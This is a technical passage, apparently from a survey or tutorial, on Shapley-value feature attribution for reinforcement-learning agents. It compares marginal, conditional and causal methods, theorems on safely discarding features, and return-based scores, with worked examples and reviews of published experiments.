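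With the visited states as the reference, every signed mean in this example is zero under both methods. If we explain only the states where the sensors read +1, the signed means equal the slopes in the table. An analyst would then report that sensor 1 raises the action by 10, lowers it by 2 or lowers it by 1, depending on the policy and the method, even though the agent behaves the same way in each case.

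Training fixes only the sum of the two weights, at −2. In a linear policy, gradient descent changes both weights equally at every step because their inputs are equal, so the difference between them stays at its initial value. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, would bring both close to −1. Marginal filling-in would then also score the sensors 1 and 1. So the marginal ranking of duplicated features may reflect the network's random starting weights or the training settings more than the task.

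Treating the two sensors as a single player avoids the problem. Both readings then come from the same state, so no impossible mixture arises, and the pair scores 2 for either policy under either method. For a linear policy, adding the two attributions in each state before taking the absolute value gives the same answer, whereas adding the two absolute means would give 22 for the second policy.

### Stacked frames, positions and velocities

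Weights like 10 and −12 may look contrived, but an ordinary controller can have them. Many agents receive stacked frames, which are the last few observations joined together, so that the network can work out how fast things move. Suppose a cart should stay at position 0, and a sensible policy is to push it back in proportion to its position and its velocity:

$$\text{action} = -2 \cdot \text{position} - 0.5 \cdot \text{velocity}$$

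If the agent observes only positions, 20 times a second, the velocity is 20 times the difference between the latest two. The same policy is then

$$\text{action} = 10 \cdot \text{previous position} - 12 \cdot \text{current position}$$

If the mean absolute deviation is 1 for position and 0.4 for velocity, marginal filling-in gives absolute means of 2 and 0.2 for an agent that observes position and velocity, and 10 and 12 for one that observes the two frames. The cart moves the same way in both cases. A reader might conclude from the second pair of values that the agent depends heavily on old information, when it is only computing a velocity.

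The positive slope makes sense here because, for a given current position, a higher previous position means that the cart is moving down the scale, so the controller pushes it up. But marginal filling-in also combines a current position of +1 with a previous one of −1, which would require a speed of 40 units per second. Conditional filling-in avoids such combinations, but it gives each frame a score of about 1, which completely hides the subtraction.

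Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest re-expressing a model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which both methods agree. For stacked frames, reporting position and velocity is a step in that direction, but it doesn't remove every dependence. A swinging leg is momentarily still at the end of its swing and fastest in the middle, so its angle restricts its speed even if the correlation between them is zero.

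### The dispute over which method is right

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal filling-in. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Changing one feature in the world may change others, but anyone can change a single input and leave the rest alone. Because the inputs cause the output, they think feature relevance should be based on what happens when one sets some inputs and leaves the others at their usual distribution. In their example, $f = x_1$ and the two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so conditional filling-in gives $x_2$ a non-zero score although $f$ does not depend on it.

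They add numerical experiments with linear models, in which they take a feature's true score to be its weight times its distance from its average. This is the marginal Shapley value itself, so marginal scores come out closer to it than conditional scores do. The experiments therefore show how far the conditional scores depart from the marginal ones, but not which are right.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional scores. Two models that give the same outputs on all realistic data get the same conditional scores, but can get very different marginal ones. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network's predictions matched the original's on 98.5% of the data, yet its marginal score for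 sex was zero. The two networks' conditional scores were similar. A chart of marginal scores could therefore hide a bias that remains in the predictions.

Their other main objection is that networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. In a synthetic test with 20 features, outliers were data points whose first five features broke the usual correlations. A model detected every outlier, but marginal scores failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two-thirds when there was more. The mixed inputs used to compute marginal scores also broke correlations, so the model treated them as outliers. Conditional scores had a far lower error rate.

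Marginal filling-in can also make the chosen-action average negative, which never happens with conditional filling-in. Frye and colleagues computed the equivalent average for classifiers, using the probability of the correct class. In a network that estimated the age of abalone from closely related weights and lengths, one feature had a large negative marginal score, which would suggest that it made the network less accurate, but all the conditional scores were positive.

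Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. Their first case is a loan applicant who wants to lower the predicted risk of default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because some features that ranked high in the conditional one barely affected the model.

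Their second case is a search for genes that influence the response to a drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to genes the model had left out. Marginal scores did better when the model spread its weights over correlated genes, as the two-sensor policy with weight decay does. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours.

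If sensor 1 sticks at 0, the policy $-2x_1$ stops responding, $10x_1 - 12x_2$ responds six times too strongly, and $-x_1 - x_2$ responds at half strength. Conditional scores are the same for all three policies, so they do not reveal these differences. Marginal scores differ, so they suit questions about faults, tampering or a redesign of the sensors. Conditional scores seem better for finding out what information an intact agent acts on, since impossible mixtures cannot distort them. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) draws a similar distinction between explaining a model and explaining the system it belongs to.

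Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise that fills in features marginally but discards every mixture that a trained classifier labels unrealistic. This prevents odd behaviour in impossible states from affecting the scores, and the scores depend less on how common each realistic state is. But it does not help with exact duplicates. When sensor 1 reads +1, the only realistic value for sensor 2 is also +1, so the scores are 1 and 1 again, even for the policy that ignores sensor 2.

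*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. An analysis of a policy should at least state which method it used. If it used SHAP's defaults, readers can assume the marginal method.

### Causal Shapley values

A third approach asks what would happen in the world if someone set a feature to a given value. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define

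$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

where $do$ means that someone forces the features in $S$ to these values, and any features that they influence change accordingly. A feature can then earn credit directly, because the model uses it, and indirectly, because it changes another feature that the model uses. Marginal filling-in counts only direct effects.

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods for a model $f = \beta x_2$, which ignores $x_1$. Both features average zero, and the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The attribution of $x_1$ depends on why the two are related:

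| Relationship | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ influences $x_2$ | 0 | $\tfrac12 \alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12 \alpha\beta x_1$ |
| $x_2$ influences $x_1$ | 0 | $\tfrac12 \alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| Both have a common cause | 0 | $\tfrac12 \alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0 | $\tfrac12 \alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12 \alpha\beta x_1$ |

The conditional scores are the same in every row because the data look the same in every row. Filling in the last column requires knowing the causes.

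With causal filling-in, the two-sensor policy $10x_1 - 12x_2$ still scores 10 and 12, because the readings have a common cause and forcing one does not alter the other. For the stacked frames, the previous position influences the current one but not the other way round. If the positions are nearly equal, the causal scores are about 4 and 6, with a positive slope for the previous frame. This is the third defensible pair of scores for the cart's controller.

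Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared marginal and causal scores on a policy trained to make a robot arm push or pull a lever to a target angle. The policy had eight features: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distance from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and desired angles. Its four outputs controlled the joints and the gripper. They ran the real robot for 15 episodes and explained the policy's actions at three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever.

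The joint angles and the distances carry overlapping information because both describe where the arm is. KernelSHAP generally gave more weight to the distances. While the arm pulled the lever, the two distances made up over half of the total size of the scores for three of the four outputs. The causal scores generally gave more weight to the joint angles, which Remman and colleagues had placed before the distances in the causal order.

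Remman and colleagues conclude that causal scores can agree better with human intuition, because it is hard to control joints without knowing where they are. This is weak evidence that the scores are more accurate. The order the researchers chose for the features largely determined which ones gained credit, and they did not alter any feature to see how the arm responded. The lever's angle came last in the order and had the lowest causal score overall at the moment of grasping. The researchers call that result curious, since the arm needs information about the lever's position.

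The study's software also required a few causal links that do not exist. The target angle is independent of everything else but still needed a place in the causal order, and the joint angles had to be treated as influencing the gripper. The study explained only single moments, but the same shift of credit over many states would move the joint angles up in a ranking by absolute mean.

### A zero score for a feature that matters

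People often drop a feature because its absolute mean is low. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, study when this is justified for marginal filling-in. By their definition, feature $i$ can be discarded over a set of states if any two states in the set that differ only in feature $i$ have the same output. The other features then determine the output.

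Whether a sensor can be discarded depends on the set of states considered. Over the reachable states of the two-sensor agent, either sensor can be discarded because the other supplies the same reading, but discarding both would leave the agent nothing to act on. If the set also includes the impossible states (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), neither sensor can be discarded for the policy $10x_1 - 12x_2$.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a feature can have a Shapley value of zero in every state of the data even though it cannot be discarded. In their example, the data form a ring in two dimensions, and the function visibly varies with feature 1 on the ring. They found the function by linear programming, which works because Shapley values are linear in the function's outputs. They divided the plane into a grid, required feature 1's Shapley value to be zero in every cell on the ring, and maximised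 the difference in output between two cells that differ only in feature 1. In the solution, the function's outputs off the ring bring the Shapley values on it to zero.

A smaller version, constructed here so that it can be checked by hand, has a natural interpretation. A pendulum's angle $x_1$ and speed $x_2$ trace out a ring as it swings. Suppose the agent observes it at four equally common moments: at rest on the right $(1, 0)$, at rest on the left $(-1, 0)$, and passing the centre in either direction, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The policy is

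$$f = x_1\,(1 - 4x_2^2)$$

The output equals the angle in every reachable state, so the speed is irrelevant. At rest, the speed is 0 and the output equals the angle. At the centre, the angle and the output are both 0.

Now take the state $(1, 0)$ and reveal the angle first. Half of the visited states have speed 0, which gives an output of 1, and the other half have speed ±1, which gives −3. The average is −1, so revealing the angle moves the expected output from 0 to −1. If the speed comes first, the expected output stays at 0, and revealing the angle then moves it to 1. The angle's two contributions, −1 and +1, average zero. The scores for all combinations of angle and speed are:

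| Angle | Speed | Reachable | Output | Score of angle | Score of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0 | Yes | ±1 | 0 | ±1 |
| 0 | +1 or −1 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ±1 | +1 or −1 | No | ∓3 | ∓2 | ∓1 |

Over the reachable states, the absolute mean attribution is 0 for the angle and 0.5 for the speed, so someone using these values to drop a feature would remove the angle, the only one that matters. Conditional filling-in correctly gives 0.5 to the angle and 0 to the speed. The correlation between angle and speed is zero, so a table of correlations would not have revealed the problem.

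Both examples use outputs chosen to produce the cancellation. They prove that a feature with a zero score can still affect the output, but they don't show how often trained networks come close to such cancellation.

### Why scores over all combinations are safe

The angle's score is not zero in the last row of the table, which suggests the remedy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended distribution, which draws each feature independently from its own values in the data. Its support is roughly the set of all combinations of observed values, whether or not they occur together. For the pendulum, it contains all nine combinations of angle and speed. They prove that a feature can be discarded over the extended support if and only if its Shapley value is zero everywhere on it.

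One direction is simple, since a feature that never changes the output gets zero. The other takes three steps:

1. The Shapley value is a difference, $A f - B f$. Here $Af$ averages the policy's output over sets of known features that include feature $i$, and $Bf$ averages it over the same sets without feature $i$. If the Shapley value is zero everywhere, $Af = Bf$.
2. In $Bf$, feature $i$ is always unknown, so $Bf$ does not depend on its value. Therefore $Af$ doesn't either.
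3. The operation $A$ turns functions that ignore feature $i$ into functions that ignore it. It is also invertible, so no two functions give the same result. Together these facts imply that only a function that ignores feature $i$ can produce an $Af$ that ignores it, so $f$ itself must ignore it.

The hard part is proving that $A$ is invertible. Each way of filling in features is a linear operation on functions, like a matrix, and dependent features make these operations interfere with one another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use results from Lie theory, a branch of algebra, to show that all of these operations can be written as triangular matrices at once. The term in $A$ for the case where every feature is known leaves the function unchanged. This term makes every diagonal entry of $A$ positive, and a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal is invertible.

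The argument fails if it covers only the reachable states, because $Af = Bf$ could hold on those states and nowhere else, as happens with the pendulum.

### Shuffling the columns

Measured scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, and both the explained states and the reference come from the extended distribution. If feature $i$ has an absolute mean of at most $\varepsilon$, there is a function $g$ that ignores the feature and satisfies

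$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - g)^2\bigr] < d^2 \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the number of features and the average is over the extended distribution.

To obtain such data, one only has to shuffle the recorded data:

1. Put the recorded states in a table with one row per state and one column per feature.
2. Shuffle each column separately, so that every feature keeps its values but loses its connection to the others.
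3. Run KernelSHAP with the shuffled table as both the explained states and the reference.
4. Average the absolute scores of each feature.

A third theorem gives the same kind of bound for KernelSHAP's scores, plus a term for how far they are from their values with unlimited data. The bound holds even if those unlimited-data values are not accurate Shapley values. The procedure works without changes to the SHAP software's code, but users should switch off the default limit of ten features.

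For the pendulum, shuffling raises the angle's absolute mean from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the speed's at 0.5, so nobody would drop the angle by mistake.

The bound is loose for policies with many features. For outputs between 0 and 1, the best constant function has a mean squared error of at most 0.25 without using any features, so the theorem adds information only if $d^2\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. This requires an absolute mean below 0.4% of the output's range for the simulated swimmer's 8 features, and below 0.034% for the ant's 27. Noise in KernelSHAP's estimates could easily exceed that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aim to make an existing practice sound; they do not recommend it as a first choice for removing features.

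### What the guarantee means for a policy

Shuffling often produces physically impossible robot states, such as one with a foot below the ground or one that combines joint angles from one moment with speeds from another. Replacing a feature with a constant while the policy runs can also create impossible states. The theorems apply to the network as a function, so they don't require the states to be possible. The extended support includes every reachable state, so a feature that scores exactly zero over the whole extended support does not affect the network's output in any reachable state.

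A high score after shuffling is less informative than a low one. The pendulum's speed scores as high as its angle, although the speed never affects the action in operation. Both sensors in the policy $10x_1 - 12x_2$ also keep their high scores, although the agent could use either one alone if its policy were adjusted. The procedure therefore reduces the risk of dropping a feature that matters, but it also keeps some unnecessary features.

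Small but non-zero scores need more caution than the theorem's wording suggests, because the theorem bounds the average error over shuffled states. Few of these states may be reachable, and the errors could be concentrated in those few. For the pendulum, each reachable state is twice as common in operation as in the shuffled data, so the error in operation could be up to twice the bound. With five two-valued sensors that always agree, it could be up to 16 times the bound. If two continuous sensors always agree exactly, a shuffled table will almost never contain a reachable state unless a reading is paired with itself, so the bound does not limit the error in operation.

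Even where the bound applies, it limits only the average squared change in the action. As the drone's obstacle flag shows, this average can be small even when the error is large in the few states where the feature matters most. Before removing a feature from a deployed agent, one should therefore compare the original policy with its replacement on recorded states, including rare ones, because these contain only combinations of features that actually occurred.

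## Influence on actions and contribution to return

Comparing two policies on recorded states shows how far the action changes when a feature is missing, but not how the change affects return. Suppose the hovering drone loses its payload reading and uses the average instead. Its thrust is off by 0.25 and it drifts slightly, but its response to the height error corrects most of the drift. If it loses the obstacle flag, it climbs into obstacles whenever it is too low. If half of the obstacle states then led to a crash that reduced the return by 100 points, the flag would contribute 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5 points per visited state, although the absolute mean ranks it last. Conversely, a feature can completely determine an action but contribute nothing to return if the alternative action is just as good.

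### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues separate three things that one might want to explain about an agent. Behaviour is what it does, outcomes are what it gets as a result, and predictions are estimates of what it will get. All three use the same Shapley formula and differ only in $v_s(S)$, the value assigned to state $s$ when only the features in $S$ are known:

| Target | Value when only $S$ is known |
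|---|---|
| Behaviour | $\mathbb{E}[\pi(X, a) \mid X_S = s_S]$, the average probability of action $a$ over visited states that match $s$ in the known features |
| Outcome | $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[G \mid s]$, the return $G$ from $s$ under an altered policy $\mu$ |
| Prediction | $\mathbb{E}[\hat v(X) \mid X_S = s_S]$, the average estimated return over the same matching states |

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $X$ is a random visited state and $\hat v$ is an estimate of the return, often a value network trained along with the policy. Whenever the agent is in $s$, the altered policy $\mu$ acts on partial information, using the probabilities from the first row, and it follows $\pi$ everywhere else. Any change in return therefore comes from acting differently in $s$.

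Only the second row requires running the agent, or a model of its environment, with features hidden. The other two are averages of numbers that the intact agent has already produced.

### The road signs in terms of return

The self-driving car turns right at its first junction and left at its second. Each turn subtracts 1 point and reaching the destination adds 10. The return is therefore 8 from the first junction onward and 9 from the second.

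At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The return is 8 with or without the features, so both score zero. At the second junction, a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode with a return of −1. Without either feature, the car turns each way half the time, for an average return of (9 − 1)/2 = 4. Either feature alone is enough to identify the junction and raise the return to 9. Whichever feature is added first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 2.5.

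| Each feature's score | First junction | Second junction | Signed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of "turn right" | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Outcome: return | 0 | +2.5 | +1.25 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

By behaviour, the features matter equally at both junctions. By outcome, they matter only at the second.

The even split, like the scores for actions, depends on how the car acts on partial information. If the car ignored distances, the direction would get all 5 points.

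The size of a feature's effect on the action can also be a poor guide to its contribution to return when several actions are possible. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a state in another grid task where the x-coordinate raised the probability of the best action more than the y-coordinate did, yet the two contributed equally to return. Knowing x also made the worst action more likely. Attributions for the best action alone do not show which of the other actions lost probability.

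### Why the value network answers another question

SHAP applied to a value network measures how much each feature helps to predict the network's output. People sometimes read the result as showing what the agent needs in order to do well, but it can miss features the agent needs. Beechey and colleagues give an example from tic-tac-toe in which the agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the return is zero from every state. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block. The outcome scores are highest for those two squares, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block and lose. The prediction scores are zero for all nine squares, because the value network outputs zero in every position.

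The opposite error is also possible. In a small grid where the best move is always north, hiding the coordinates changes neither the agent's moves nor its return, so the outcome scores are zero. But the agent's return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. When the agent is in the lower row, revealing the y-coordinate lowers the estimated return from 8.5 to 8, so its prediction score is −0.5.

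A feature can have opposite signs for the two targets. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a small version of Mastermind, in which it guesses a two-letter code made of As and Bs. After guessing AA, it learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code is AB or BA. This clue scores positive for outcome because the agent needs it to choose a good next guess, but negative for prediction because it is worse news than a clue of zero, which would have revealed the code.

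Prediction scores help identify which circumstances the agent associates with high return, as in Sequeira and Gervasio's StarCraft analysis. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute to features the gap between the Q-values of the best action and an alternative. This gap is closer to the agent's decision than a single Q-value, as the battery example showed. But a Q-value estimates the return when the agent will see every feature afterwards, so the gap does not show what would happen if the agent had to act without one of them.

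### One return score for the whole policy

For a global score, the 2023 paper hides features in every state instead of one. Its method has four steps:

1. For each set $S$ of features, build the policy $\pi_S$ that acts only on those features in all states.
2. Find the return of $\pi_S$ from each starting state.
3. Compute the Shapley values of these returns for each state.
4. Average them over the states that the original policy visits.

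A five-square grid from the paper is small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. From square 1 it moves east to square 2, then north through squares 3 and 4 to the goal. It never visits the fifth square. Every move, including a move into a wall, gives a reward of −1, and the goal gives a reward of 10. The agent spends 1/7 of its time in square 1 and 2/7 in each of squares 2, 3 and 4.

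If it knows neither coordinate, it moves north with probability 6/7 and east with probability 1/7 wherever it is. From square 1, it then takes seven tries on average to go east. The returns are:

| Known in every state | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Average over visited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, or x only | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7.71 |
| y only | 3.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 9 | 7.21 |
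| Neither | −0.5 | 6.5 | 7.67 | 8.83 | 6.50 |

Because Shapley values are linear, the formula applies directly to the last column. Revealing x first adds 1.21 and revealing it second adds 0.50, for a score of 0.86. Revealing y first adds 0.71 and revealing it second adds nothing, for a score of 0.36.

The paper reports 1.43 and 0.64 instead. Weighting square 1 by 2/7 and square 2 by 1/7 gives exactly those values, so the calculation may have swapped the two frequencies. The x-coordinate ranks first either way.

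Averaging over starting states would give the return lost per episode. The average return from squares 1 and 2 is 6.5 with both coordinates and 3 with neither. The paper argues for averaging over visited states because starting states would otherwise get undue weight, especially in tasks that never end. For tasks with short episodes, the starting-state average seems easier to interpret.

Hiding features everywhere may lead the agent to states that the original policy never visits. If the car turned left at the first junction, it would reach signs that do not appear in the recorded data. Conditional filling-in gives no probabilities for such states, so the analyst has to supply a rule.

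Averaging continuous actions creates another problem. Suppose a drone flies left around some kinds of tree and right around others. If it does not know which kind is ahead, the average command is to fly straight into the tree. Part of the measured loss in return then comes from the averaging, since a drone that picked either side at random would do better.

### Why the signed average is informative here

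The signed mean of a feature's attributions to an action is zero over the visited states because the average output is the same whichever features are known. The average return is not the same, as the last column of the grid table shows. An agent that knows less acts differently and earns a different amount. The outcome scores therefore average to something other than zero, and the global scores add up to

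$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \text{average return with all features} - \text{average return with none}$$

which is 7.71 − 6.50 = 1.21 for the grid. The sign also has a clear meaning: a positive score means that knowing the feature helps, averaged over what else the agent may know. No absolute value is needed.

A feature can still have a negative score in a single state, even under an optimal policy. If features are hidden only in square 2 of the grid, knowing y alone lowers the return from 6.83 to 6.5, because the agent then knows that it is in the bottom row and goes east more often, as if it were in square 1. The y-coordinate scores −0.17 in square 2 and +2 in square 1. Averaging over states can hide opposite effects on return as well as on actions, so the scores for individual states are worth checking. Beechey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the average of the one-state outcome scores gives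 useful insight.

A plausible explanation of these scores can also be wrong. In a simulated taxi task, the 2023 paper reported that the taxi's y-coordinate contributed more to return than its x-coordinate, and explained that knowing y helped the taxi avoid penalized attempts to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. The 2025 paper reports that the two scores had been swapped by accident. The explanation sounded plausible because it considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

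### The cost, and FastSVERL

Hiding features in every state requires evaluating one altered policy for each set of features. That is feasible for the simulated swimmer's 8 features but not for the ant's 27. Hiding them in one state at a time requires a separate evaluation for each set in each state.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* reduces this second cost with a method called FastSVERL, which trains three networks:

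1. The first predicts the policy's action probabilities when some features are hidden.
2. The second predicts return. Its inputs are the agent's current state, the state to be explained and the set of known features, so one network replaces all the separate evaluations.
3. The third learns to output the Shapley values directly from the second network's predictions.

The second network can learn from the agent's old training data or from new runs with features hidden. The network learned faster from old data in the tests, but this approach works only if the data covers the states that the altered policy would reach.

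The main accuracy test used a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values can be computed. All three networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01, or a typical error of less than 0.1 in a game where the player loses 1 point for each wrong guess. Errors carried over from one network to the next, so the Shapley values were less accurate when the third network learned from estimated returns instead of exact ones.

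Larger games had 24 to 36 features and up to 280 billion states. The third network's training settled after about 600,000 updates in each of them, so the number of updates needed did not rise with the size of the game. This does not show that the return scores were accurate, because exact values were already infeasible to compute for a game with 15 features, and a network can learn to reproduce the errors of the one before it.

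FastSVERL computes outcome scores by hiding features in one state at a time. Averaging these scores over visited states gives a global summary, but not the same one as the 2023 score, which is computed with features hidden in every state. In the five-square grid, the averages are 0.71 for x and 0.29 for y, while the 2023 scores are 0.86 and 0.36. They differ because an agent that lacks a feature throughout an episode can make several mistakes in a row.

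### Attributing loss in supervised learning

The same distinction exists for models that make predictions from fixed data. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE, which attributes the reduction in a model's loss instead of its output:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

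Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ is the loss, $f_S$ is the model's average output given the features in $S$, and $f_\varnothing$ is its average output given none. Each SAGE value is the signed average of a feature's loss attributions for single data points. These attributions do not average to zero because the correct answers provide an outside standard, as rewards do for an agent.

A small example shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each taking the values +1 and −1 with equal probability. The correct output is $x_1$, but a badly trained model outputs $x_1 + x_2$. Both features have an absolute mean of 1 because the model relies on them equally. With squared error as the loss, the SAGE values are +1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, because using $x_1$ reduces the error and using $x_2$ increases it.

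In their comparison of methods, Covert and colleagues class the mean absolute SHAP value as unrelated to performance. They also show that SAGE can help identify a faulty feature. When they shifted the month by one in a bank's marketing data, the model's accuracy fell and the month's SAGE value dropped sharply. Shuffling one feature at a time is simpler, though, and may often be enough. They retrained models on thousands of feature subsets and checked how well the sum of each method's scores predicted the loss. Across five data sets, shuffling did about as well as SAGE.

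SAGE is easier to compute than the return scores because hiding a feature in one data point does not affect the next, whereas an agent's mistake changes the states it faces afterwards.

### Replacing return with a chosen behaviour

Return combines everything that the reward function counts into one number, but a user may care about one habit in particular. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour measure as any function $m(\pi)$ that assigns a number to a policy, with higher values meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, they suggest

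$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\bigl[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\bigr]$$

where $D$ is a fixed collection of observations in which the car is close behind another. They propose putting $m$ in place of return in the 2023 method, so that each feature gets a score for its contribution to tailgating. They have not implemented this.

This measure is an average of action probabilities over $D$, so by linearity the proposal gives each feature a score equal to minus the signed mean, over $D$, of its attributions for "slower". Computing the scores therefore requires no new runs of the agent, but they would all be zero if $D$ contained all visited states in their usual proportions. Measures that are not linear in the policy's output, such as the average size of a trade, do not reduce to signed means in this way.

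Rachum and colleagues' driving example shows why such a measure might be useful. An agent on a simulated four-lane highway lost 1 point for a collision and gained up to 0.4 per step for speed. It first learned to slow down and keep right, which reduced collisions. After about 4 million steps of training, it began to speed up and crashed more often, because the reward gained from extra speed exceeded the reward lost in crashes. Features that encouraged risky driving could then have positive return scores. Rachum and colleagues measured the risky driving by the average probability of the fatal action in six hand-picked observations, each taken shortly before a crash. Six observations may miss other ways of crashing, and they acknowledge that choosing suitable observations can be very difficult.

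### Habits that cost no reward

The main objection to return-based scores is that they miss any habit that the reward function does not penalise. The sign at the first junction has a return score of zero, yet it determines which of two streets the car takes. If one street passes a school, residents would care about that choice even though it does not affect the return. The habit could also lower the return after training, for example if roadworks closed the right-hand route. A car that still followed the sign would get stuck, and return scores calculated before the roadworks would not have revealed this risk.

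Scores for actions reveal such habits but cannot show which ones matter for performance. A feature that strongly affects the action but has a return score near zero needs a closer look, because its effect may be harmless, it may help in some states and hurt in others, or the reward function may be missing something. A feature with a small effect on the action and a large return score, like the drone's obstacle flag, should be kept. It is worth reporting both kinds of score because neither case can be identified from one alone.

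Runs of the agent with features hidden can record collisions, energy use or time spent near pedestrians as well as return, and the Shapley formula applies to each of these totals separately. This adds little computation, since the runs take most of the computing time, and it covers at least the side effects that someone chose to record.

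## What happens when features are removed

If a ranking shows what a policy depends on, hiding a high-ranked feature from a trained agent should reduce its return more than hiding a low-ranked one. In 2024, Engelhardt and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks. The absolute mean predicted the drops in return well in two tasks, moderately in three and not at all in one.

### Blinding one feature at a time

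They trained one agent per task. One agent lands a spacecraft, and the other five make simulated robots move quickly in one direction. The experiment had four steps:

1. Rank the features by absolute mean, combined across motors.
2. Pick one feature and replace it at every time step with its average over the explained states.
3. Run this "blinded" agent for 100 episodes and average the return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every feature, and plot the returns against the importance scores.

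| Task | Features | Return with all features | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 279 | −0.83 | −0.97 to −0.30 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.91 | −0.98 to −0.57 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.04 | −0.62 to +0.58 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,470 | −0.69 | −0.88 to −0.31 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.53 | −0.81 to −0.07 |
| Ant | 27 | 5,967 | −0.56 | −0.77 to −0.22 |

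A negative correlation means that the agent earned less return when it was blinded to the more important features, as expected. The study reports only the correlations. The intervals come from the standard formula, which treats each feature as an independent data point, so they are only a rough guide.

Engelhardt and colleagues observe that the relationship is strongest in the simpler tasks. That may be right, but the intervals for Swimmer and Ant overlap, and each task had only one agent. No one appears to have published a direct replication, so it is unclear how much the correlations would change with another training run.

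A straight line accounts for 83% of the variation in blinded returns for Swimmer but only 31% for Ant, as measured by the squared correlation. In the more complex tasks, for many pairs of features, blinding the lower-ranked one did more damage. The ranking is therefore good enough for a first overview of a policy, but not for deciding whether a particular sensor can be removed.

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents that defend a computer network using three types of feature. SHAP ranked the agent's previous action last of the three, but removing it still noticeably affected performance, so ranking last does not mean a feature is irrelevant.

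*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of language models with the measured effects of changing those features. The size of the scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26 to 0.28. In the linear case, SHAP's correlation with the direction of the effects was close to zero, while the weights of a simple linear classifier reached 0.41. Language models differ greatly from control policies, but the result fits the earlier finding that the sign of an attribution poorly predicts the direction of a feature's effect.

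### Where the ranking failed

Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of the agents that did badly after losing a low-ranked feature. In every case, the robot fell or reached a state the task defines as unhealthy, which ends the episode early. A fall can eliminate most of the return even if the action that caused it was only slightly wrong.

The paper suggests two explanations for the failures: SHAP handles interactions between features badly, and some tasks are unstable. The recordings support the second explanation, but it may not fully account for the failures, since the correlation was weaker in HalfCheetah, where a fall does not end the episode, than in Walker2d, where it does.

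In Swimmer, the average return hid what happened in individual episodes. The rear rotor has to swing to the opposite side from the front tip. An agent that can't see the tip's angle can still see its angular velocity, but that velocity is zero at both ends of the swing, so the agent has to guess the side. It swims well if it guesses correctly and stops completely if it doesn't. If half the episodes had a return of 340 and half had a return of 20, the average would be 180, even though no episode had that return. A removal test should report the spread of returns and the share of failed episodes as well as the average.

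Hopper, a one-legged robot, lost most of its return whichever of its 11 features was removed. The remaining return was nearly the same each time, so any ranking had little variation to predict. The near-zero correlation therefore does not show that the ranking is wrong about which features affect the actions most.

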